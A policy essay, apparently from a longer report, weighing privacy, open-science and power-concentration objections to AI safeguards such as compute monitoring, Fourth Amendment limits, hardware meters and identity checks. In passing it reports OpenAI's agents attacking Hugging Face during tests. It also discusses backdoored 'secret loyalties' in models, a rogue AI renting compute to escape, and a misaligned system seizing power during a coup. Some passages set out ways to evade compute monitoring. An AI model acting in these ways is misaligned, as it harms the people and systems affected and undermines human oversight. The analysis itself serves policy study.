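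Others accept that severe risks are real. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term dangers seriously but objects to focusing only on general intelligence. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute described its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She favours established risk-assessment methods.

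The camp's better answer is to ask who would hold the new powers. In a letter reported in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, Gebru and other signatories write that governments already use technology to "surveil and oppress" their communities. The people least able to survive a catastrophe may therefore also be at the greatest risk from the safeguards against one. This is a serious objection to identity checks on ordinary users, but a much weaker one to inspecting the developers of the largest models. Such inspections would expose few vulnerable people to surveillance and are close to the independent audits that Birhane and colleagues want.

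## The cases from privacy, open science and fear of concentrated control

The harm-focused camp, free-market think tanks and some of the people who worry most about an AI catastrophe all fear that safeguards will become tools of control, but they differ over whom to distrust. Civil libertarians worry mainly about governments watching and censoring people, while open-science advocates worry mainly about a few companies deciding who may work on the best models. Some who fear catastrophe think that whoever controls those models, in a company or a government, could use them to seize power.

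### Powers that outlast their purpose

Governments often respond to a real threat by giving their agencies new powers. Civil libertarians argue that these powers tend to stay after the threat has passed. Secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the agencies still need the powers, and officials find other uses for the information they collect. On this view, people should judge a monitoring power by what a bad future government could do with it.

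A common American example is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and they routinely pick up Americans' messages too. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), Guariglia testified to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the FBI had searched the communications of at least several thousand Americans without a warrant. According to EFF's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026), Congress postponed the law's expiry several times before the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026. A power of this kind can therefore end, but this one lasted about eighteen years and ended only because Congress had given it an expiry date.

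China offers an example closer to AI. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, the Chinese government at first only required companies to register algorithms after deploying them. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. The case illustrates how a duty to register can become a licensing requirement if the regulator is free to delay its answer. But it is a poor guide to what the US government would do, because a one-party state can expand its powers more easily than a government that faces independent courts.

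AI also makes existing records more revealing. Guariglia points out that surveillance used to be expensive, which protected people because an agency could follow only so many of them. An AI system can now use the websites someone visits, the posts they like and the location of their phone to infer that they attend a particular mosque. Guariglia is worried about what governments will do with AI and doesn't discuss compute monitoring, but his point also applies to the records that monitoring would create. A list of who rents compute reveals much more once software can easily combine it with everything else an agency holds.

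Some civil libertarians go further and treat anonymity and publication as rights, which a government can't override just because the expected benefit is large. The free-speech group FIRE objects in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that identity checks burden the right to speak and listen anonymously. Coleman (2026), in *Senate's rush to regulate AI chatbots is bad for everybody*, makes the same complaint about a Florida proposal that would in effect require everyone to identify themselves before using a chatbot. FIRE is mostly fighting state chatbot bills, which have little to do with catastrophe, but its objection would apply to any safeguard that makes ordinary users prove who they are. On publication, Guariglia says companies should be able to release new models without asking the government's permission.

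Civil-liberties groups disagree about safeguards for frontier models, however. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) opposes mandatory licensing, and its vice president Samir Jain called the implications of licensing "deeply concerning" in *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI Lawyer Says* (2026). But in *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025), CDT urged California to make developers disclose their safety practices in detail and to encourage outside experts to test models before release. In slides for Kentucky lawmakers, Coleman (2026) lists compulsory risk assessments among the disclosures that could amount to compelled speech. By contrast, the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties institute at New York University, faults Congress in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) for failing to step in. It notes that only Congress could establish and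 fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them.

People who fear concentrated control have recent grounds to distrust the government. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found this unconstitutional and, EFF reports, issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicts that a government with the power to approve models would use it to punish companies it dislikes.

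The best answer to these objections is that the government already has powers it can use to restrict models, even if no formal vetting power is created. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary testing scheme under which companies could give the government up to 30 days to examine a model. Before that scheme could have started, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that voluntary review leads to opaque, improvised control of releases, and that mandatory vetting would be better. A statute could set standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, but it would restrain the government only if it also limited the older powers. Otherwise officials could use whichever was more convenient.

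The civil-libertarian case also depends on having a less intrusive way to deal with the danger. Guariglia told Congress that limits on releasing models are unnecessary because the government can harden its insecure computer systems. Hardening them is a reasonable response to hacking, but it does nothing about an engineered disease. Two weeks after his testimony, EFF conceded that even the cyber risks might eventually justify limited regulation.

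### Safety through wide access

Open-science advocates think that closing off the best models would make people less safe. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, set out an early version of the argument. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences. His reasoning goes like this:

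1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can build one that is impossible to misuse.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee of safety therefore has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.
3. People with the full model can modify it, study its workings and use it to build better models, so they pull further ahead of everyone else.
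4. Criminals and rival states will still get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft, and rich organisations can train their own.
5. The rule would therefore mostly disarm the public, including the people best able to find faults and build defences.

Howard argues that licensing will be an unnecessary nuisance if progress in AI stalls, but that if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will give a few companies, and the board that licenses them, more power than any state. Unlike most objections to safeguards, his argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, so someone who expects superintelligence can't dismiss it by saying that he underestimates the technology.

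He wants governments to regulate how people use models and to protect the places where misuse would do the most damage. Securing every benchtop DNA printer that could produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this approach resilience, and prefer it to nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous models from spreading. Howard cites an earlier analysis in which they warned that letting only a handful of companies build the best models would create a monoculture. If thousands of hospitals, banks and schools all rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit that flaw at all of them.

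For hacking, at least, Guariglia offers practical ways to act on the idea. He attributes at least 65 per cent of software vulnerabilities to programming languages that lack memory safety, a feature that automatically catches certain common bugs. Replacing software written in those languages in critical systems would remove many of the faults AI could find. He also wants the government to disclose the vulnerabilities it discovers. The National Security Agency kept one called EternalBlue secret to use for spying, and hostile states and criminals later used it too. He argues that as AI makes such faults easier to find, different people will more often discover the same one, making it less useful to keep secret.

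In 2023 Howard wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That looks far too relaxed after the events of 2026. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and rules limited to finished products wouldn't have applied.

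Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026, doesn't depend on either claim. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he rejects the view that AI should be open whatever the risk. His slogan is "Safety is error correction." He says medicine, aviation and engineering improved because capable people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. In AI, the universities that produced much of the underlying research can barely get access to the best systems built on it.

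Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently make the company's product give worse answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. He complains that the company thought the decision was its own to make. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, with its own large supply of compute and access to state-of-the-art models, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He admits that its budget would never match those of the largest companies.

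A commons of this kind could coexist with some restrictions, because a scientist can study a model in a secure facility without anyone publishing its weights. Aviation, which Konwinski uses as an example of openness, also has strict rules. Investigators publish the causes of crashes, but manufacturers need a certificate before an airliner can carry passengers. Amodei also draws on aviation when he asks for an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

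The argument for openness depends on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The Commerce Department's June restrictions provide some evidence that it does. EFF cites an open letter from cybersecurity experts who complained that the restrictions kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix faults before adversaries could exploit them. But a fix doesn't protect anyone until people install it. Suppose defenders find and fix a bug within a day, and a hospital takes two months to update its computers. Doubling the number of defenders might bring the fix forward by a few hours, but the hospital would still be exposed for two months, and attackers with the same model could exploit the bug during that time. Guariglia, who favours openness, says that this delay is long for far too many critical systems and that some can't be updated at all.

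Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, which would make defence there harder still. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government couldn't reverse a release if defenders turned out to be slower than Howard hoped. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* accepts that open models enable research and spread useful tools, but says developers should open a model only after a rigorous risk assessment has shown it is safe.

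### Seizure of power as a catastrophe

The policy institute Chatham House (2024) published an essay calling concentrated power a fundamental AI risk that only wider access can reduce. Some people focused on catastrophic risk agree about the risk but doubt that only wider access can reduce it. They count a small group using AI to seize a country as a catastrophe, alongside engineered pandemics and loss of control of AI.

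Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this case in 2025 in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and engineers, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. A head of government might build AI forces that obey only one person. A developer might hide a secret loyalty in models that an army later adopts. A few people might keep exclusive access to AI with unmatched abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

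An attempted coup using AI could also lead to loss of control over the AI. A commenter in the online discussion of the report argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to take power for them and couldn't easily have humans keep it in check, so a misaligned system would have an unusually good chance to take power for itself.

This explains why someone can want both strong safeguards and strong limits on whoever runs them. Without safeguards, a company can develop these abilities in private, but badly designed safeguards let an official decide who gets them. Tight security around model weights keeps out thieves but also leaves the abilities with the few who already have them. A licensing system that left only one developer would be simple to supervise, but it would remove the rivals who might expose or resist a plot. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Politico that many of the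 most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. In her view, extra barriers to release would lengthen the time a company has an advanced model that independent experts can't examine.

Inspecting the largest developers looks better on this count, because inspectors could search for hidden loyalties and unexplained uses of compute. Much depends on whom they report to, since an inspectorate that answered only to a president would give that president a detailed picture of the most powerful systems in the country. The White House's voluntary scheme raises a mild version of this problem. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the scheme gives the government early, privileged access to models and doesn't mention privacy or civil liberties.

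Amodei's June essay, which asks for a government power to block dangerous models, also proposes limits on the state:

- Autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps with judges or a legal panel holding an "off switch".
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people.
- Police and intelligence agencies should lose the ability to buy Americans' personal data in bulk and analyse it, a practice EFF also wants to stop.
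- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

He would limit the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would also need protection against political favouritism. He thinks companies need checks too, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The last item on the list is the most original, because it would spread some of AI's power to ordinary people without requiring anyone to publish model weights.

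Within days of the essay, the government restricted Amodei's own models. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argues that Anthropic had directly asked for the restriction. That is unfair to the proposal, which called for a third-party assessment and safeguards against arbitrary decisions, whereas the Commerce Department relied on a general power over exports. Still, the argument is a reasonable warning to anyone designing such a power, because the government that eventually uses it may ignore the conditions that made it acceptable.

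The same difficulty affects every limit on Amodei's list. The injunction against the Pentagon shows that courts can still restrain a government that needs other people's cooperation. People who fear an AI-enabled coup worry about a government that no longer needs that cooperation and could ignore a judge's off switch or build weapons without one. The limits, and people able to enforce them, would have to be in place before AI became that powerful. The agency responsible for protecting America's critical infrastructure from cyberattack was one of three that were to set up the new model tests. The Brennan Center reports that it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

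## Whether monitoring compute requires surveillance

How intrusive compute monitoring is depends on what the inspector examines. An inspector who only counts the chips in a building learns very little about anyone, while one who reads the code and data on those chips could learn a company's trade secrets or see a hospital's patient records. Most proposals fall between these two.

### The ladder of intrusion

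It helps to think of the options as a ladder. Each step up detects more and exposes more.

| What the monitor sees | What it can detect | What it reveals about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and power use | Sites large enough for a big training run | The size and rough location of a data centre, but almost nothing about who uses it |
| Billing data, such as chip-hours | Customers who have bought enough compute for a big run | The scale and timing of their work |
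| Workload classification | Jobs that look like AI training | The kind of computing they do |
| Code and data | What they are training, and perhaps why | Potentially everything, including personal records and unpublished research |

Counting chips needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by exchanging timed messages with servers in known places, although anyone who extracted its secret key could fake its replies. Monitors could also look for signs of AI training in electricity use. Ansari notes that training the language model BLOOM consumed about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts. But climate simulations and financial modelling also draw a lot of power for long periods, and no published study measures how often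 a monitor would mistake them for AI.

A cloud company could add up the chip-hours it already bills (one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and raise an alert when a customer reached a set fraction of a threshold, without looking at any code. The totals are still commercially sensitive, because a rival could infer from a sudden jump that a new model is coming. They are of little use to a regulator unless someone has verified who the customer is, and each provider's totals cover only the work done on its own machines.

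Workload classification uses patterns in power, network traffic and memory use to guess what a job is. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alerts can still be false if few jobs are AI training. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the classifier gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alerts would be false. The share of false alerts would be lower on a cloud that mostly serves AI developers. It would be higher if customers tried to disguise their work, which nobody has systematically tested.

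A false alarm is a nuisance if an alert leads to a phone call, but hundreds of innocent customers lose their privacy if alerts lead to inspections of code. Scher and Thiergart describe avoiding some of this guesswork by limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. They could still answer users' questions in text, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and nobody would need to see the code they run.

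Only a model's code and data can show much about its purpose, and even they may not be enough for a general-purpose model. A regulator can end up needing them without having planned to. The US Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. A provider can't work out those capabilities from a bill, and Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, points out that the draft never explained how providers would determine them.

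### Who falls within a threshold

At a high threshold, the least intrusive methods can do a lot. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a plausible figure for an H100. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A run of this size would take 289 days on 10,000 chips, or about 990 years on the eight chips in a typical single server. A regulator interested only in such runs can therefore ignore hobbyists, most universities and nearly every start-up. It can also ignore ordinary computers, since high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

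This reassurance may not last. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, much smaller users will be able to achieve the same capability, even if chips get no faster.

| Years from now | Training compute for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in a year | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 990 years |
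| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 37 years |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 33 | 4 years |

A government could then leave the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which would allow small users to train models that once counted as dangerous without being monitored. To keep covering those models, it would have to lower the threshold and start monitoring university departments and small companies.

The better choice depends on the danger. Ansari notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If an old model becomes harmless once defenders have better ones, which is plausible for some kinds of hacking, the threshold can rise with the frontier and monitoring can stay limited to a few large companies. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen may be just as dangerous five years later. Stopping that capability from ever spreading would require monitoring that gets more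 intrusive over time, even if it begins with a handful of firms. The threefold rate is only an estimate, but a slower rate would just delay the problem.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

American law treats different levels of monitoring differently. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and government action generally counts as a search when it intrudes on privacy that a person can reasonably expect. In the 1970s the Supreme Court developed a large exception, known as the third-party doctrine. It held that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips held by their bank (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or in the phone numbers they dialled (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979), because they had voluntarily given that information to a company. A cloud company's usage records are much like a list of dialled numbers.

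The Court narrowed the exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained seven days of a suspect's location records from his mobile network without a warrant, and the Court called this a search. Such records show visits to doctors, homes and political offices. People also can't take part in modern life without a phone, so they don't really choose to share its location.

Lu applies these cases to cloud computing and concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect figures such as the amount of compute a customer buys, but probably does protect encrypted data and code. She argues that encrypting data is like locking a briefcase, because the customer has deliberately tried to keep others out. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected to this idea in 2001, comparing encryption to a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Defenders of the lock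 analogy answer that someone can learn a language but can't guess a key. In a later case, Kerr supported the government but accepted that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers" (*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Several courts have allowed Google and Facebook to scan for images of child abuse because the companies chose to do so and the law required them only to report what they found. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's draft would have been constitutional on the same grounds, since it asked providers to report what they knew without ordering them to search. A law that made providers examine customers' training data would probably make them government agents under the Amendment.

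Automatic alerts are a harder case because federal appeals courts disagree about what happens when officials open a flagged file that no company employee has viewed. Two have held that the officials went beyond the company's own search, while two others found no violation in similar circumstances. The same question would arise if an official opened a job that a workload classifier had flagged. Providers might argue that customers consented in the terms of service, but courts also disagree about that argument, and the largest cloud companies' terms leave customers in control of their data.

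### What *Chatrie* changed

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court moved the law further towards privacy in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 metres. They started with 19 users, narrowed the list to nine and then got the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, even though they covered only about two hours and came from a third party.

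For compute monitoring, the most important part of the decision is Justice Elena Kagan's comparison of the records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they sit on Google's servers. Lu, writing before the decision, had to reason by analogy from phones to the cloud and relied heavily on encryption. A customer's code and training data now have a more direct claim to protection, possibly even without encryption. The Court also refused to make an exception for short searches, so a regulator couldn't easily defend inspecting private code by saying it had looked at only a few minutes of a training run.

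Billing data is different because *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law, though they now cover less, as the law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could eventually protect somebody's Amazon purchases. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, the privacy scholar Solove (2026) argues that the ruling dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine, and that an "exhaustive chronicle" of someone's life is enough on its own to trigger protection. A monthly total of chip-hours is nothing like such a chronicle, so a government demand for it would be harder to challenge than a demand for a minute-by-minute log of every job a researcher ran.

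The ruling leaves customers with a good constitutional argument against inspection of their code and data, but they could still lose. The U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether the warrant itself was valid. The warrant requirement it described concerns searches for evidence of crime, so a safety regulator could argue that its inspections are different. In *Carpenter*, the Court also expressly declined to consider collection for foreign affairs or national security, and a government would probably describe compute monitoring that way.

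Cloud companies could raise a separate objection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Lu expects courts to allow a duty to report plain facts, such as when a training run took place and how much compute it used. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help criminals would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the company would have to give an opinion.

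Lu thinks a duty to build a way around customers' encryption would probably be unconstitutional. In the closest precedent, from 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to bypass the security of a gunman's iPhone. Apple challenged the order, partly on free-speech grounds, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never settled the question. Lu's argument depends on treating code as speech, and she adds that encryption expresses a provider's public commitment to privacy. That addition seems to go too far, since it would let almost any company turn a product feature into protected speech by advertising it. Her practical objection is stronger. A general backdoor would expose every customer to find a few, and those few could add their own encryption.

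### Proof without exposure

Engineers may be able to ease this conflict. Cloud companies already encrypt data in storage and in transit. Confidential computing also protects data during use, by processing it in an isolated part of the hardware that the cloud company can't read. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it. This makes the most intrusive monitoring harder, because a provider can't inspect what it can't see, but similar hardware could let a customer prove that it was following a rule. A simple version might work like this:

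1. The developer and the regulator agree on a small program that counts the operations in a training run.
2. The program runs in protected hardware, where neither of them can alter it.
3. When training ends, the program gives a single answer, such as "below 10^26 FLOP".
4. The chip signs the answer with a secret key, and the regulator checks the signature.

The regulator learns the answer without seeing the data or the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes similar ways to verify what data a developer used, how many chips it connected and where those chips were. Outside experts could also test a model without getting a copy of it.

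But a signed answer covers only one job, and a dishonest developer could run another somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that it doesn't have enough unexplained chip-hours left to break the rule. A centre with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. To show that it didn't complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, the operator has to account for a little over 18 million of them, or about a fifth. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, it would have to account for more than 99 per cent. Lower thresholds therefore cover smaller users and also require much more information from large ones.

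Technologies for monitoring compute are at different stages of development. Confidential computing is an ordinary commercial product, and NVIDIA supports it on its AI chips, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government. Tamper-resistant meters on the chip itself are much further off, although they would take up little space. One design that Ansari describes uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, or at most about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone determined to cheat could probably interfere with them.

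Ansari cites an estimate that the new meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began now, that point would come in 2032 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the compute needed for today's frontier capabilities would by then have fallen by a factor of more than 400. Governments that want monitoring sooner will have to rely on billing records and physical inspections, which are less private or less precise than the hardware might one day be.

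### The Clipper chip

The US government has tried to build access for itself into hardware before. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy of it between two federal agencies. Investigators with legal authorisation could obtain both halves and listen in. Officials presented this as a compromise that would give the public strong encryption and let the police keep their ability to wiretap.

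The Clipper chip failed within a few years. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, foreign customers had no reason to want phones whose calls the US government could decrypt, and people could get encryption elsewhere. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, also showed that users could bypass the government's access and still use the encryption. The design was secret, so outsiders had had little chance to find the flaw earlier.

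A compute meter could avoid the central mistake of the Clipper chip, which gave the government a way to listen to private conversations. The meter could be made incapable of reporting anything but a number, and some proposals use open-source security designs that anyone can check. Customers would still have to trust that no later version reported more. People could reject Clipper by buying a different phone, but buyers of advanced AI chips have few suppliers and would have almost no alternative if the main chip makers all had to install the same meter.

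Hardware like this also raises concerns besides privacy. The same research covers chips that work only with a valid licence. Even if such a chip revealed nothing about its owner, whoever issued the licences could switch it off, which should trouble anyone who fears concentrated control more than surveillance.

### Where monitoring is weakest

Compute monitoring works best on a company that rents or owns thousands of chips in known places and has a reputation to lose. It is less effective when users own their hardware, split their work between providers, or adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Like other compute controls, it is weakest against a government, which can control the building, the records and the inspectors' access. Scher and Thiergart think an agreement between states might therefore have to cover even fairly small data centres.

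A regulator who counted only training compute would also miss capabilities that a model gains after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe several ways to get more out of a model without changing it, such as giving it tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A second survey, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model did more computing each time someone used it.

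One response is to monitor how people use models. Ansari finds that commercial products already contain the basic technology for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, although none of the 20 looks adequate against a state that runs its own models. Monitoring use would be much more personal than monitoring training runs, because a record of queries can show what a particular person asked about an illness or a legal problem, while a record of a training run mostly concerns a company. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want governments to consider other measures too, including making society more resilient to attacks. That wouldn't require anyone to read people's queries, but it would be slower than monitoring them and probably less effective against some dangers.

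## Whether checking and recording users is worth the loss of privacy

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would attach names to the compute records that cloud companies already keep. Some AI companies already go further by checking their users' identities and storing what users type.

### What a cloud company would ask

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, most cloud customers would never notice the checks. The threshold could start at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million. The provider would get warnings when a customer's usage reached, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the full threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

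The customer would have to prove that it legally exists, name its directors and board members, and say in general terms what it wants the compute for. The provider would ask for more personal details about the customer's key staff and "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It might record their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers, and check them against official registers. It wouldn't look at the customer's code or data.

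The provider would also report some customers to the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, a request for far more compute than leading models need, and strong links to a "country of concern". One such link is a director's current affiliation with a research institution there, so a start-up could be reported because of where its chief scientist also works. Apart from that, the intrusion is small for a company spending tens of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim point out that such a company would already have given its bank much the same information.

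The customer's purpose is much harder to check. Training a new model and running an existing one both take a lot of chips, so heavy use doesn't show which one a customer is doing, and confidential computing can hide the customer's data. A dangerous customer with valid documents and a plausible story would probably pass. The scheme would be more useful for letting the government know who is working near the frontier, and for cutting someone off once there is a reason to. A provider can switch off chips at any time if it rents them out, but can't take them back if it has sold them.

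Customers could also split their orders. If one bought 40 per cent of the threshold from each of three cloud companies, it would have 120 per cent in total, and none of the three would see even the first warning. The companies could catch this by comparing customer records, though antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. This method wouldn't help if the buyer used a different shell company for each order.

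In a footnote, the 2023 proposal called for providers to confirm that each customer is a genuine legal entity, partly to stop a rogue AI system from renting chips for itself. That scenario is easier to imagine now, after the attack on Hugging Face. But running copies of a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so a compute threshold set for training would miss the start of such an escape.

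### What the Commerce Department proposed

The US Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 covered only foreign customers, but its identity checks applied to much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that cloud companies and their resellers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, and identify each account's real owner. When a foreign customer trained a very large AI model, the provider would also have to report the expected compute, the start and finish dates, and the customer's security practices, including past breaches. The department could then order the provider to close the account.

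The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The reports on AI training came from President Biden's order of October 2023. Officials also wanted to see whether Chinese companies were renting advanced chips that export controls stopped them from buying.

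Privacy objections mostly concerned the identity checks. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a comment filed with the department, argues that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everybody. Thousands of providers would then hold personal and payment details for years, which would attract hackers. The draft's definition of a cloud service included free trials and anything on which customers could run their own software, so it would cover people who rent a small server to store their photos. The group also objected to exempting providers that voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement, because it thought this would reward companies for handing over customers' information without a court order.

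A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo suspect that the French AI company Mistral had some influence on that view.

US officials could reply that the rule would at first affect only the handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. This is a fair defence of the training reports, but it doesn't help the person with the photo server. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had reported. This would resolve much of the French complaint, though it depends on governments trusting one another.

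Egan and Heim themselves suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks on all customers and thorough ones on those above the threshold. But this would lose the main advantage of their scheme, which is that it exempts almost all customers from checks.

The department planned to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but no final version is on record. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that was the legal basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the broader and more intrusive half of the rule kept its legal basis.

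### Identity checks for using a model

While the cloud rule stalled, AI companies started checking users voluntarily, mainly because of hacking. A security engineer testing her employer's server may send a model exactly the same request as a criminal attacking that server, and a cautious model will refuse both. "Trusted access" programmes relax some of those refusals for people who have proved their identity.

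OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents identity checks as a way to admit more people. The company says it doesn't want to choose by hand who gets to defend themselves, and that know-your-customer checks are an objective test it can automate. This argument has some merit, because a user who hands over a passport gets an ability the company would otherwise withhold, and a user who declines can still use the ordinary model. Under the Commerce Department's checks, a user who declined could not have kept a cloud account.

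OpenAI's check is fairly demanding. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a process, run by a company called Persona, that includes a government ID check, further know-your-customer checks and signals such as device health. OpenAI says individual applicants must also be at least 18, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key.

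Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026, also through Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out student cards, photocopies and digital driving licences. Persona holds the ID and a selfie, and Anthropic decides how long to keep them. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* adds that people whose accounts look fraudulent may get a chance to prove their identity before Anthropic bans them. That is better than an immediate ban for an honest user with a passport, but it is less helpful to someone without acceptable ID.

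An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend to do, so a first-time criminal can pass it. Still, someone whose legal name is attached to an account has more to lose and will find it harder to return after a ban. People who fail the check can also go elsewhere, and Goemans and colleagues warn that malicious users may turn to open-weight models. The benefit of the check therefore depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than models anyone can download.

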